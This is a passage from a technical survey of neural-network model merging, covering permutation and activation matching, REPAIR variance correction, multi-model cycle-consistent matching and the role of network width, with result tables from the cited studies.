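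| DEEP-ALIGN | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| DEEP-ALIGN, then Sinkhorn-based training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

On VGG16, weight matching and activation matching both made the barrier about twice as high as it was without matching. The last row shows that much better matches existed for the same networks, so different learned features cannot be the only reason the two methods failed. They chose poor matches, either because the search stopped too early or because neurons with similar weights or activations do not always merge well.

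### What weight matching changes

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that weight matching barely brings two models closer together, which suggests that it works in some other way. They measured the distance between pairs of separately trained networks before and after matching, and the loss barrier at the midpoint. A negative barrier means that the merged model had a lower loss than the average loss of its parents.

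| Network and data | Distance removed by weight matching | Barrier after weight matching | Distance removed by learned matching | Barrier after learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.035 | about 0% | 0.060 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.167 | about 0% | 0.119 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | −0.183 | 2.9% | −0.342 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 20.3% | −0.033 | 8.9% | −0.037 |

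The bound on an averaged model's loss depends on the squared distance between its parents, so reducing that distance by 7% lowers the bound by only about 13%, too little to explain these results. Ito and colleagues also estimated the barriers from the slope and curvature of the loss around each model, a method that should work if the models are close. The estimates were 2.96 for VGG11 and 7.52 for ResNet20, far above the measured values.

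Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part detects one direction vᵢ in the layer's input, multiplies it by a strength sᵢ (the singular value), and writes the result along the output direction uᵢ. Reordering neurons rearranges the entries of the vectors but cannot change the strengths. This is not an obstacle, because the strengths turned out to be almost the same in ten separately trained networks. The networks differed in their directions. For one layer, the total that weight matching maximises becomes

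Σ sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ (uᵢᴬ · P_ℓ uⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · P_{ℓ−1} vⱼᴮ)

with the sum over all pairs i and j. The strongest directions contribute most, so weight matching mainly lines those up and leaves many of the weaker ones misaligned. Before matching, the directions of the two models were nearly perpendicular. Afterwards the strongest ones were partly aligned, although the score was only about 0.2 for VGG11 and ResNet20, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ito and colleagues also found that the inputs to hidden layers lie mostly along the strongest directions, so aligning these preserves most of a layer's output even if the rest of the weights disagree. Their argument considers one layer at a time, and they say it remains unclear why it explains the behaviour of whole networks so well.

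Activation matching gave nearly the same pattern, but learned matching left the strongest directions almost perpendicular while reaching similarly low barriers. Ito and colleagues also matched models B and C separately to A, then measured the barrier between B and C without matching them to each other. For VGG11 the barrier was 0.14 after weight matching and 2.17 after learned matching, and for ResNet20 it was 0.29 and 1.69. Learned matching had found an order of neurons that suited each pair, but not a consistent correspondence between features. Moving a skill between models probably requires that consistency, so a low barrier is not a sufficient reason to prefer learned matching.

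### Similar weights, different behaviour

Weight matching assumes that neurons with similar weights do similar things, which is not always true because a neuron's response also depends on its inputs. For example, the incoming weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But if the second input is usually much larger than the first, two neurons with these weights behave very differently. For the input (1, 50), the first neuron outputs 6 and the second outputs 0 after the ReLU.

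Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Pretrained Model Merging*, found many such pairs in a layer of a ResNet50. When they merged neurons in pairs, the merged neuron that behaved most like both of its parents came from parents with similar weights and similar activations. They therefore combined the two kinds of similarity:

S = α S_weights + (1 − α) S_activations

Their method, MuDSC, starts from the activation match and then goes through the layers repeatedly, as in weight matching, but uses the combined scores.

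One test of the combined scores used ResNet20 models trained from separate random starts, one on half of the classes in CIFAR-100 and the other on the remaining half. The merged models reached 16.5% accuracy on all 100 classes with a naive merge, 41.3% with weight matching, 44.3% with activation matching and 45.5% with the combined scores. Another test merged pairs drawn from 12 vision networks trained for different tasks, such as estimating depth or detecting edges. On a scale where 100 is the original model's performance and 0 is the performance of always predicting the average, the four methods scored 56.5, 61.1, 76.6 and 77.4, in the same order.

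Most of the gain over weight matching comes from using activations, since adding weight similarity brought only another 1.2 and 0.7 points in these two tests. In the first test, Xu and colleagues also chose α separately for each pair of models by trying values on the training data, which takes extra computation. For ResNet50 models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, the gain almost vanished. A naive merge and weight matching both had 74.5% accuracy, and matching with the combined scores reached 74.7%.

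### A search that commits later

Activations are not always available, for instance when the training data is private and no similar inputs exist. Horioka and colleagues tried to improve matching from weights alone. The standard algorithm settles on a complete match each time it visits a layer, even if the scores barely favour it, and a wrong choice then distorts the scores in neighbouring layers. Their method keeps the match soft at first. It goes through the layers from input to output, computes the same score matrix S as weight matching, and solves the assignment problem to get a provisional match P̂. It then sets

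P = P̂ [τ M(τ) + (1 − τ) I]

where M(τ) is P̂ᵀS with its singular values raised to the power τ, and I is the identity matrix. At τ = 1 the formula gives S itself, so every possible pairing still has some influence on the neighbouring layers. At τ = 0 it gives the one-to-one match P̂. The method uses τ = 1, 0.5 and 0 in turn, and finishes with ordinary weight matching.

Horioka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example in which weight matching moves away from the order they define as correct. The example is not convincing, because that order has a total similarity of −1, while the first step of weight matching already reaches 62. The order they call correct scores poorly on the objective that weight matching maximises, so the method is not stuck at a poor value of its objective here.

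Their experiments are better evidence. They merged neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that each store a three-dimensional scene and can draw it from any angle. For each of eight scenes, they trained two NeRFs from different random starts and measured the quality of the averaged network's images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher is better.

| Method | Uses activations or training images | Image quality (dB) |
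|---|---|---|
| Naive merge | No | 6.2 |
| Weight matching | No | 11.1 |
| Progressive alignment | No | 14.4 |
| Activation matching | Yes | 16.2 |

Progressive alignment took about 6 seconds, compared with about 154 seconds for ten runs of weight matching with random layer orders. The result depends on the values of τ. Quality was 12.9 with two steps instead of three and 13.5 with five, so finer steps did not help, although all three versions beat weight matching. The experiment covered only one pair of random seeds. Horioka and colleagues consider the comparison with activation matching unfair, because activation matching requires choosing camera positions and running both networks. That is reasonable when no inputs are available, but activation matching is probably worth trying first if both models can be run on suitable inputs.

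### Matches that are not one-to-one

All the methods so far end with a reordering, but some methods can match a neuron to a mixture of others.

Singh and Jaggi use optimal transport, the mathematical theory of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. The neurons in a layer of A hold equal shares of one unit of material, as do the neurons in the same layer of B. The cost of moving material between two neurons is the distance between their activations or their incoming weights. The solution is a table T of how much material to move from each neuron in A to each neuron in B.

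Optimal transport can also match layers of different widths. If A has two neurons and B has three, each neuron in A holds 1/2 of the material and each neuron in B must receive 1/3. The optimal plan might send 1/3 from A1 to B1, 1/6 from A1 to B2, 1/6 from A2 to B2 and 1/3 from A2 to B3. B1 is then matched to A1, B3 to A2, and B2 to the average of the two. If the layers have the same width, the exact solution is a one-to-one match. *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023) describes how to get softer matches in that case too, by adding a penalty that spreads the material out more the stronger it is.

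Singh and Jaggi go through the layers once, from input to output, adjusting each layer's incoming weights to fit the match found in the previous layer. Fusing six VGG11 models this way took only about 15 seconds on one graphics card. But the method never goes back to correct an early match, and its weight-based version ignores outgoing weights.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) goes further. Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues found that one-to-one activation matching failed to pair between 25% and 50% of neurons with their most correlated partner, as happened to A1 in the three-neuron example. Their method, which they describe in *Harmony in Diversity* (2024), first finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's neurons that are most strongly correlated with each other. It then finds the next most correlated pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Together these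 pairs define a matrix T_ℓ that translates B's activations in layer ℓ into A's coordinates. The merged weights are

W_ℓ = ½ (W_ℓᴬ + T_ℓ W_ℓᴮ T_{ℓ−1}⁻¹)

The formula is the same as for reordering, except that T can be any invertible matrix. But B may no longer compute the same function after the translation, because mixing neurons before a ReLU can give a different result from mixing them after it. If two neurons have the values 3 and −2, adding them first gives ReLU(1) = 1, but applying ReLU first gives 3 + 0 = 3.

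Horoi and colleagues judged that the extra flexibility was worth this drawback. They merged pairs of networks trained from different random starts and measured test accuracy, averaged over three or four merges.

| Method | VGG11, CIFAR-10 | ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | ResNet20 (8 times wider), CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 (4 times wider), ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' average | 87.3% | 69.2% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
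| Naive merge | 10.5% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 0.1% |
| Weight matching | 55.4% | 21.4% | 74.3% | 45.4% |
| Activation matching | 54.4% | 28.8% | 72.9% | 51.5% |
| Optimal transport | 53.9% | 29.1% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| CCA | 82.7% | 31.8% | 75.1% | 63.6% |
| Ensemble | 89.7% | 73.5% | 81.0% | 77.6% |

CCA was the best merging method in every column, by a wide margin on VGG11 and ImageNet. Weight matching and activation matching each beat the other on some networks, so neither is a safe default. Optimal transport gave results close to those of activation matching, as expected for layers of equal width. Even with CCA, the ordinary ResNet20 lost more than half of its accuracy, and no merged model was as accurate as its parents.

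## Averaging the matched weights, for two models and for more

Once matching has put corresponding neurons in the same positions, the merge averages their weights. Averaging can ruin a network even when the match is good, but simple corrections can undo much of this damage. With three or more models, the matches between different pairs can also contradict each other.

### Variance collapse

In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) measured how much each neuron's activation varies across inputs in merged networks and their parents. For each layer, they summed these variances and divided the merged network's total by the average of the parents' totals. In a merged fully connected network with 35 layers, this ratio fell almost to zero by the last layer. In VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, it fell more than tenfold by the final layers. They call this drop variance collapse.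 A neuron with almost no variance gives nearly the same value for every image, so the outputs of these layers barely distinguish one image from another.

A short calculation shows where the variance goes. In the first hidden layer, the merged network and both parents receive the same input, so a merged neuron's value before the ReLU is exactly the average of the parents' values, X1 and X2. If both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, then

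Var((X1 + X2)/2) = ¼ (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) = (0.5 + 0.5ρ) σ²

Averaging two perfectly correlated neurons (ρ = 1) keeps all the variance. Jordan and colleagues found that matched neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.4, so their average keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 of it. Two uncorrelated neurons would keep 0.5, so matching reduces the loss of variance but does not prevent it.

If every layer kept 70% of the variance it received, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, would remain after ten layers. Without matching, about 0.1% would remain. This calculation is exact only for the first layer. From the second layer on, the merged network's inputs differ from those of either parent, so a merged neuron's value is no longer the average of two known values. Jordan and colleagues expect the loss to compound with depth but do not prove it, though their measurements are consistent with this.

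### Restoring the variance

Their remedy, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each neuron of the merged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the average of its parents' values. For a merge that is not half and half, the targets are weighted averages, with the same weights as the merge. The procedure has five steps:

1. Match the neurons and average the weights.
2. Run training data through both parents and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel before the ReLU. In a residual network, do the same for the output of each residual block.
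3. Insert a batch normalization (BatchNorm) layer at each of these points in the merged network. Such a layer subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by one stored number and adds another. Set these two numbers to the target standard deviation and mean.
4. Run about 5,000 training examples through the merged network, so that the new layers can measure its actual means and standard deviations.
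5. Freeze these measurements and fold the new layers into the weights before them. The result has the same size and shape as its parents.

For example, if the matched neurons in the two parents each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.4, the merged neuron's standard deviation is √0.7, or about 0.84, so REPAIR multiplies its values by about 1.2.

Jordan and colleagues also tried calculating this factor from the parents alone, a shortcut that is exact only for the first layer. On MNIST, it kept the accuracy of merged fully connected networks above 90% for up to 27 layers, compared with 6 layers without a correction. The shortcut was not enough for ResNet50 on ImageNet, which needed the full procedure.

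| Networks | Data | Merged accuracy before REPAIR | Merged accuracy after REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50, twice as wide | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the correction reduced the barrier, measured here as the rise in test error, from 76 to 20 percentage points. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the barrier fell to 1.5 points. Jordan and colleagues compare the 1.5 points with a barrier of 16 points, but that figure is Singh and Jaggi's earlier result with optimal transport. Jordan and colleagues' own parent networks had an accuracy of 95.5%, so their barrier before the correction was almost 30 points.

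A barrier of 20 points is still large, likely in part because rescaling cannot make two neurons more correlated. The average of two neurons with a correlation of 0.4 has a correlation of about 0.84 with each of them, and multiplying it by a constant does not change that. The next layer therefore receives a signal that has the right strength but is still partly wrong.

REPAIR also needs data, though not labels, so using it after weight matching gives up that method's main advantage of not needing data. Because REPAIR changes the weights after averaging, the repaired network no longer lies on the straight line between the two original networks. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a low barrier after REPAIR is therefore not linear mode connectivity in the strict sense.

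### The role of the normalization layer

Many image networks already contain BatchNorm layers, but these do not remove the need for REPAIR. BatchNorm uses the mean and variance of the current batch only during training. At test time it applies a fixed scaling and shift based on stored averages. A merged network inherits these averages from its parents, and they are too large for its shrunken activations, so the variance still collapses.

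Layer normalization (LayerNorm) recalculates the mean and variance across a layer's neurons for each input, both in training and at test time. Jordan and colleagues suggest that this stops the shrinkage in one layer from compounding in the next. They merged pairs of ResNet20 networks, eight times wider than usual, on CIFAR-10.

| Normalization | Merged accuracy before REPAIR | Merged accuracy after REPAIR |
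|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| LayerNorm | 90.3% | 93.2% |

This explains why Ainsworth and colleagues, who had replaced BatchNorm with LayerNorm, could merge wide ResNets with no barrier when Singh and Jaggi could not, despite using a more flexible matching method. In Jordan and colleagues' training setup, ResNet20 was less accurate with LayerNorm (92.4%) than with BatchNorm (93.6%). The zero-barrier result should not be expected to hold for standard ResNets, which use BatchNorm, unless the merge includes a correction.

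For networks with BatchNorm after every convolutional layer, most of that correction only requires running training data through the merged network so that the existing BatchNorm layers recalculate their stored averages. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, this gave the merged network 53.2% accuracy, and also correcting the outputs of the residual blocks raised it to 56.5%.

### Vanishing features

Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, split the activation of a layer into two parts:

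f(x) = g(x) + h, where h = f(0) and g(x) = f(x) − f(0)

Here h is the activation for an all-zero input, which depends only on the weights and biases, and g(x) is what the actual input adds. Only g varies between inputs, so variance collapse means g has shrunk. Qu and Horvath merged two eight-layer linear networks trained on MNIST and found that g shrank towards zero with depth while h grew, becoming larger than g in the final layers.

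Averaging usually makes weights smaller, because weights that disagree partly cancel. Suppose each merged layer passes on its input at 0.8 of the proper strength. After ten layers, the input's contribution is at 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its proper strength, but a bias added in the ninth layer has passed through only one more layer and is still at 80%. If all the outputs shrank by the same factor, the highest-scoring class would stay the same, which matters for very wide networks. But late biases shrink less than the input's contribution, so they push every input towards the same answer.

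This account suggests a weakness in REPAIR, which adds the parents' average mean back after rescaling. That mean does not depend on the input, so it can overwhelm a weak signal. Qu and Horvath tested two alternatives. RESCALE multiplies each activation by the same factor as REPAIR but does not shift it. Bias calibration needs no data because it only shrinks the biases, with more shrinkage in deeper layers. For an equal merge, the bias in layer l is (½)ˡ times the sum of the parents' biases.

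They also tried keeping the first few layers of both parents separate and merging only the rest. Each input passes through both sets of early layers, and the merged layers process their combined output. The table shows test accuracy for pairs of VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 after activation matching. The parents reached 91.9% and 91.7%, and the ensemble reached 92.9%.

| Correction | All layers merged | First 6 of 14 layers separate | First 8 of 14 layers separate |
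|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| REPAIR | 39.1% | 50.6% | 87.4% |
| Bias calibration | 82.9% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| RESCALE | 84.7% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| *Parameters, compared with one parent* | 1× | 1.08× | 1.2× |
| *Computation, compared with one parent* | 1× | 1.49× | 1.67× |

REPAIR made these merged networks worse, although Jordan and colleagues had found small barriers after REPAIR for VGG networks of up to 19 layers on the same data. Differences in the networks or their training may explain the disagreement. Qu and Horvath found that REPAIR was still the best correction for residual networks and on ImageNet. Neither correction is a safe default, but both need little enough compute to try on the same merge.

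With eight layers kept separate and RESCALE applied, the merged network was more accurate than either parent, but it needed two-thirds more computation. Keeping twelve layers separate gave 92.9% accuracy even with a naive merge of the rest, but needed almost as much computation as an ensemble. Leaving early layers unmerged can help, even though separately trained networks have the most matching neurons there, because an error in an early layer passes through every later one. The approach was less efficient for ResNet50 on ImageNet, where the merged network matched its parents only when far more layers stayed separate.

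Corrections of this kind cannot fix every failure. *Debugging ReBasin* (2026) describes a way to separate the causes. The method first aligns the two models' activations while both are running, which avoids averaging weights, and then adds the constraints of a real weight merge one at a time. On CIFAR-100, the main problem for narrow ResNets was that layers on the same residual stream must use the same alignment, and no single alignment suited all of them. In narrow networks, alignments found by training did better than those calculated by formula, but the difference disappeared as the networks widened.

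### Models fine-tuned from different base models

Two people may fine-tune different base models for different tasks and then want a single model that can do both. Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, tested whether matching makes this possible. They trained two VGG16 networks separately on ImageNet and fine-tuned copies of each on image tasks such as recognising food, satellite scenes and tissue samples. They then merged up to 12 fine-tuned models, half from each base:

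1. Match the second base model to the first by their weights.
2. Average the two matched base models to get a stand-in for a shared base.
3. Apply the reordering from step 1 to every model fine-tuned from the second base.
4. Merge all the fine-tuned models with methods designed for models that share a base.

Step 3 assumes that fine-tuning does not change which neurons correspond. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* provides some support for this, finding that a reordering that aligns two trained networks also aligns their partly trained versions at each stage of training.

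Even after matching, the variance in the merged model shrank with depth, and its activations moved further from those of the fine-tuned models. Sharma and colleagues first tried REPAIR, with statistics from a mixture of data from all the tasks. This helped with four tasks but failed badly with more, because the variance became far too large. Their own method, TACT, stores a separate correction for each task, which gives each channel the mean and variance it had in the model fine-tuned for that task. REPAIR instead uses an average over the parent models as its target.

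The table shows the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, averaged over the tasks. In the masked merge, each task uses only the parts of the combined weight changes that matter most to it.

| Base models and correction | Plain average, 4 tasks | Plain average, 12 tasks | Masked merge, 4 tasks | Masked merge, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bases, matching only | 43.4% | 29.8% | 58.4% | 42.4% |
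| Two bases, matching and REPAIR | 55.7% | 6.8% | 59.8% | 5.1% |
| Two bases, matching and TACT | 76.8% | 55.3% | 92.9% | 88.2% |
| One shared base, no correction | 70.9% | 54.4% | 95.8% | 89.8% |
| One shared base, TACT | 88.9% | 73.4% | 97.4% | 92.1% |

With TACT, models from two bases merged about as well as uncorrected models from one base. But TACT also helped models with a shared base, so they still merged better when both groups were corrected. The gap was much smaller for the masked merge than for the plain average. Retraining only the final classification layer gave a small gain, so the mismatch between the old classifiers and the merged model's output was only part of the problem.

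TACT and the masked merge both work only if the task an input belongs to is known. TACT adds only about 0.4% more parameters to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but the result is one set of weights with a separate set of corrections for each task. The experiment also used only two base models, because the available evidence for matching covered only pairs of networks.

### Why pairwise matches can contradict each other

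To merge models A, B and C, each neuron needs a single position that suits all three. Matching each pair separately does not guarantee this. Following a neuron from A to its match in B, then to that neuron's match in C, and then back to A may lead to a different neuron.

This can happen even if every pairwise match is the best possible. Suppose each model has two neurons, each neuron's two incoming weights form an arrow of length 1, and all outgoing weights are the same. A's arrows point at 0° and 180°, B's at 60° and 240°, and C's at 120° and 300°. The best match between any two models pairs arrows 60° apart, because the only other choice pairs arrows 120° apart. From A's neuron at 0°, the matches lead to B's at 60°, then C's at 120°, and then A's other neuron, at 180°.

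Matching B and C to A avoids the contradiction but leaves B and C badly matched to each other, even though each is well matched to A. A's neuron at 0° shares a position with B's at 60° and C's at 300°, which are 120° apart.

Something similar happens in trained networks. In Ito and colleagues' experiment, using learned matching to align models B and C to A left a high barrier between B and C. *C²M³* (Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues, 2024) sent models around the full loop using Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching. The returned model was about 41 units from the original in weight space and in a different low-loss region. Even with only two models, the match from A to B may not be the reverse of the match from B to A, because the search can stop at different solutions.

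### Giving all the models one shared order

Crisostomi and colleagues prevent contradictions by matching every model to a common order of neurons, which they call the universe. Each model X has its own permutation P_X, and the match that takes Y's order to X's is

P_XY = P_X P_Yᵀ

Going around the loop from A to B to C and back to A then gives

P_AC P_CB P_BA = (P_A P_Cᵀ)(P_C P_Bᵀ)(P_B P_Aᵀ) = I

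The neighbouring permutations cancel, so every neuron returns to its own position whatever the individual permutations are. The method, C²M³ (cycle-consistent multi-model merging), looks for the permutations that maximise the total similarity between the reordered models' weights across all pairs of models, then averages the models in the shared order.

The search uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which updates all the layers together. At each step it calculates how much each possible pairing of neurons would add to the total similarity, solves an assignment problem for each permutation, and moves the current match partway towards the solution. It repeats this until the total stops improving. With two models, C²M³ was about as accurate as Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching, but it always gave the same result, whereas the older method's accuracy varied by up to 10% with the random order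 in which it visited the layers.

The table shows the test accuracy after merging five networks trained from different random starts. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters. MergeMany, Ainsworth and colleagues' method for merging several models, repeatedly matches one model to the average of the others.

| Method | Fully connected, EMNIST | ResNet, EMNIST | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
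| Naive merge | 3% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| MergeMany | 86% | 3% | 37% | 10% |
| MergeMany and REPAIR | 86% | 3% | 50% | 57% |
| C²M³ | 87% | 27% | 40% | 11% |
| C²M³ and REPAIR | 87% | 60% | 69% | 62% |

On the fully connected networks and VGG, C²M³ was only slightly better than MergeMany. On VGG, almost all the improvement came from REPAIR. Variance collapse should be worse with more models. If n matched neurons have pairwise correlation ρ, their average keeps (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of the variance. With ρ = 0.4, this is 0.7 for two models, 0.6 for three and 0.52 for five. C²M³ itself does not use data, but its best results need REPAIR, which does.

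A simpler way to avoid contradictions is to choose one model as the reference and match all the others to it. When Crisostomi and colleagues did this with five ResNet20 networks, the accuracy depended heavily on the choice of reference and was as low as 65% for one of them. C²M³ was about as accurate as matching to the best reference, and it doesn't require finding that reference. It also merged up to 20 fully connected networks with an accuracy above 98%. With ResNet20 networks, accuracy went up and down as the number of models grew, possibly because some models are harder to match than others.

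### When every pair merges but the group does not

Matches that agree with each other can still be poor. Zheng and Allen-Blanchette, in *Beyond Pairwise* (2026), matched 24 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 by their weights and looked at triples in which every pair merged well. More than 90% of these triples did not merge well when all three networks were combined.

To describe the pattern, they used a measure from topology called β₁. In a diagram with a point for each network, a line between any two that merge, and a filled triangle for any three that merge together, β₁ counts the independent loops of lines that the triangles do not fill in. It reached 122, and the maximum for 24 networks is 253.

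They then used Hodge decomposition to split the barriers between the networks into three parts. The gradient part comes from differences between individual networks, the curl part from conflicts within triples, and the harmonic part from loops that no combination of mergeable triples can fill. When they matched all the networks to one central network, 25.5% of the total energy (the sum of squares) was harmonic. Changing how much each network counted in the average could not reduce this share.

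Matching the networks along a spanning tree did reduce the harmonic share, from 25.5% to 1.8%, and β₁ fell from 75 to 5. A spanning tree is a set of links, here 23, that connects all the networks without forming a loop. The links leading to each network determine its neuron order, and without loops they cannot contradict each other. Zheng and Allen-Blanchette chose the tree with the least harmonic energy.

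However, the total barrier rose by 15%. The new matching mostly moved the incompatibility into the gradient and curl parts, which existing merging methods can handle. This makes the tree a better starting point for those methods, but it may not help a plain average. Zheng and Allen-Blanchette leave open whether the same patterns appear in larger networks.

Three models that merge poorly after weight matching may still merge well if their neurons are reordered differently. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, also found that search methods designed for two models can fail with several. Their method, STE-MM, extends learned matching to find the reorderings of all the models together. The merged model's test loss was nearly the same as the original models', and the barriers between all the reordered pairs were small.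 As they merged more models, the loss curved less sharply around the merged model.

This suggests that their earlier experiment failed because it trained the matches separately, not because it learned them. Training the matches together needs data and more computation than weight matching, so it makes most sense when weight matching followed by REPAIR has already failed.

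## How width and training settings decide the result

Many of the merges that worked well in earlier experiments used networks much wider than the standard versions. Ainsworth and colleagues tested the effect of width by training pairs of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at several widths and matching each pair by weights. A barrier remained at the standard width, but it shrank as the networks widened. It nearly disappeared at four times the usual number of channels per layer for VGG-16 and 32 times for ResNet-20. Making every layer 32 times wider multiplies the number of weights by about 1,000, which makes the network very large for such small images.

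A failed search is one possible explanation for the barriers at normal width. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect another, that more general linear maps connect the layers of separately trained networks and reordering neurons is enough only when the networks are very wide. The comparison by Horoi and colleagues gives this little support, because width made far more difference than the kind of map. Even CCA, which can mix neurons, did far worse on ordinary ResNet20 networks than on wider ones.

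More width does not always help, though. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer trained to imitate another network. As these networks widened, the barrier after matching fell, rose and then fell again (a double descent curve), so a small increase in width could make a merge worse.

Width also helps, but less, when several networks have to share one order of neurons. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues matched two networks to a third. The barrier between the two fell with width but stayed much higher than when they were matched directly to each other.

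Alignment can also fail for reasons other than width. Ainsworth and colleagues report failures on MNIST with VGG networks, and with fully connected networks when the learning rate was too low for SGD or too high for Adam, two common training algorithms. They also had trouble with ConvNeXt, an image classifier in which many filters each process a single channel. These filters tie the order of a layer's outputs to the order of its inputs, so there are few ways to reorder the network's channels.

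### Barriers early in training

Ainsworth and colleagues also matched pairs of fully connected networks at different points in training. Early on, the barrier was high even after matching, and it fell gradually as training continued.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity* suggests that matching can fail early in training because the search misses a good reordering, not because none exists. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues used two VGG-16 networks trained separately on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the training data). They matched the finished networks, then applied the same reordering to copies saved earlier in the two runs. The error barrier between the finished networks was about 70 percentage points without reordering. With it, the barrier was between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training. But when they ran weight matching directly on the early copies, it failed until about epoch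 80.

Weight matching probably works less well early in training because it depends on large weights, which appear late. Deleting the smallest weights did not affect the match, but deleting weights at random made it worse. Layers near the input also became matchable earlier than deeper ones. For partly trained networks, it is better to match later versions of the same two networks and apply the resulting neuron order to the earlier ones. If no later versions exist, activation matching is better because it was generally more robust than weight matching in the experiments.

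### A pair that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks by hand that have a kind of mismatch more width or a better search would not fix. The networks classify points (x₁, x₂) in a square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. A point is positive if x₁ is below zero and x₂ is above zero. Each network has two hidden layers of two neurons, and h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the first layer.

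| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | ReLU(1 − x₁) and ReLU(−x₂) | ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂ + 1) |
| Second layer | ReLU(1 − h₁) and ReLU(h₂) | ReLU(h₁) and ReLU(1 − h₂) |
| Output | minus the sum of the second layer | minus the sum of the second layer |

Inside the square, 1 − x₁ and x₂ + 1 are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Both models therefore compute exactly the same function:

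f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)

This is zero for the positive points and negative for the others, so with a threshold at zero both models classify every point correctly. Model A cuts off x₂ at zero in the first layer and x₁ in the second, while model B does the reverse.

With two neurons in each of two layers, we can reorder B's neurons in four ways. Two of these give an average network that outputs −1 everywhere and so classifies every point as negative. The other two give −ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which classifies a point as positive when x₁ ≤ x₂. In all four cases, the average network misclassifies a quarter of the square.

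Reordering moves neurons only within a layer, so it cannot match a feature that two networks compute at different depths. Ainsworth and colleagues argue that one could build this mismatch into larger networks, for instance ResNets in which some blocks pass their input on unchanged. They could not explain why SGD tends to avoid such pairs of networks.

### Merging very wide networks without matching

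The width experiments described so far all matched the neurons first. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2026), Ito, Yamada and two co-authors tested whether wide networks need this step. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, at increasing widths. Then they averaged pairs of separately trained networks without reordering their neurons, and recalculated the stored BatchNorm averages where there were any. The merged networks' accuracy rose steadily with width until it was close to the parents' accuracy, and the trend was the same on CIFAR-100.

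The table gives the barriers at the midpoint for the widest networks, with and without weight matching. The accuracy barrier is how many percentage points of accuracy the merged network loses compared with its parents.

| Network and data | Width | Accuracy barrier, no matching | Accuracy barrier, weight matching | Loss barrier, no matching | Loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
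| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Merging without matching gave better results in three of the table's four rows, but according to the appendix, matching tends to lower the barrier at every width. Results vary widely between repeated merges, so the table is weak evidence that matching makes merging worse. In both the table and the appendix, matching helps narrower networks, and its benefit nearly vanishes at the largest widths.

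Merging without matching also needs wider networks than merging with it. At eight times the usual width, Horoi and colleagues' ResNet20 networks lost only a few points of accuracy when merged after weight matching, but merging them without matching still failed. Matching can therefore decide whether a merge succeeds when networks are wide enough to merge with it but too narrow to merge without it.

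The loss barriers in the table include a correction. Without it, the merged networks predicted the right classes but with too little confidence, so their loss stayed high. Ito, Yamada and their co-authors fixed this by multiplying all the logits, the raw outputs that the softmax function turns into probabilities, by one constant, the inverse temperature. They chose the constant on 20% of the test set and measured the loss on the remaining 80%. The correction does not affect the accuracy figures, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes which class scores highest.

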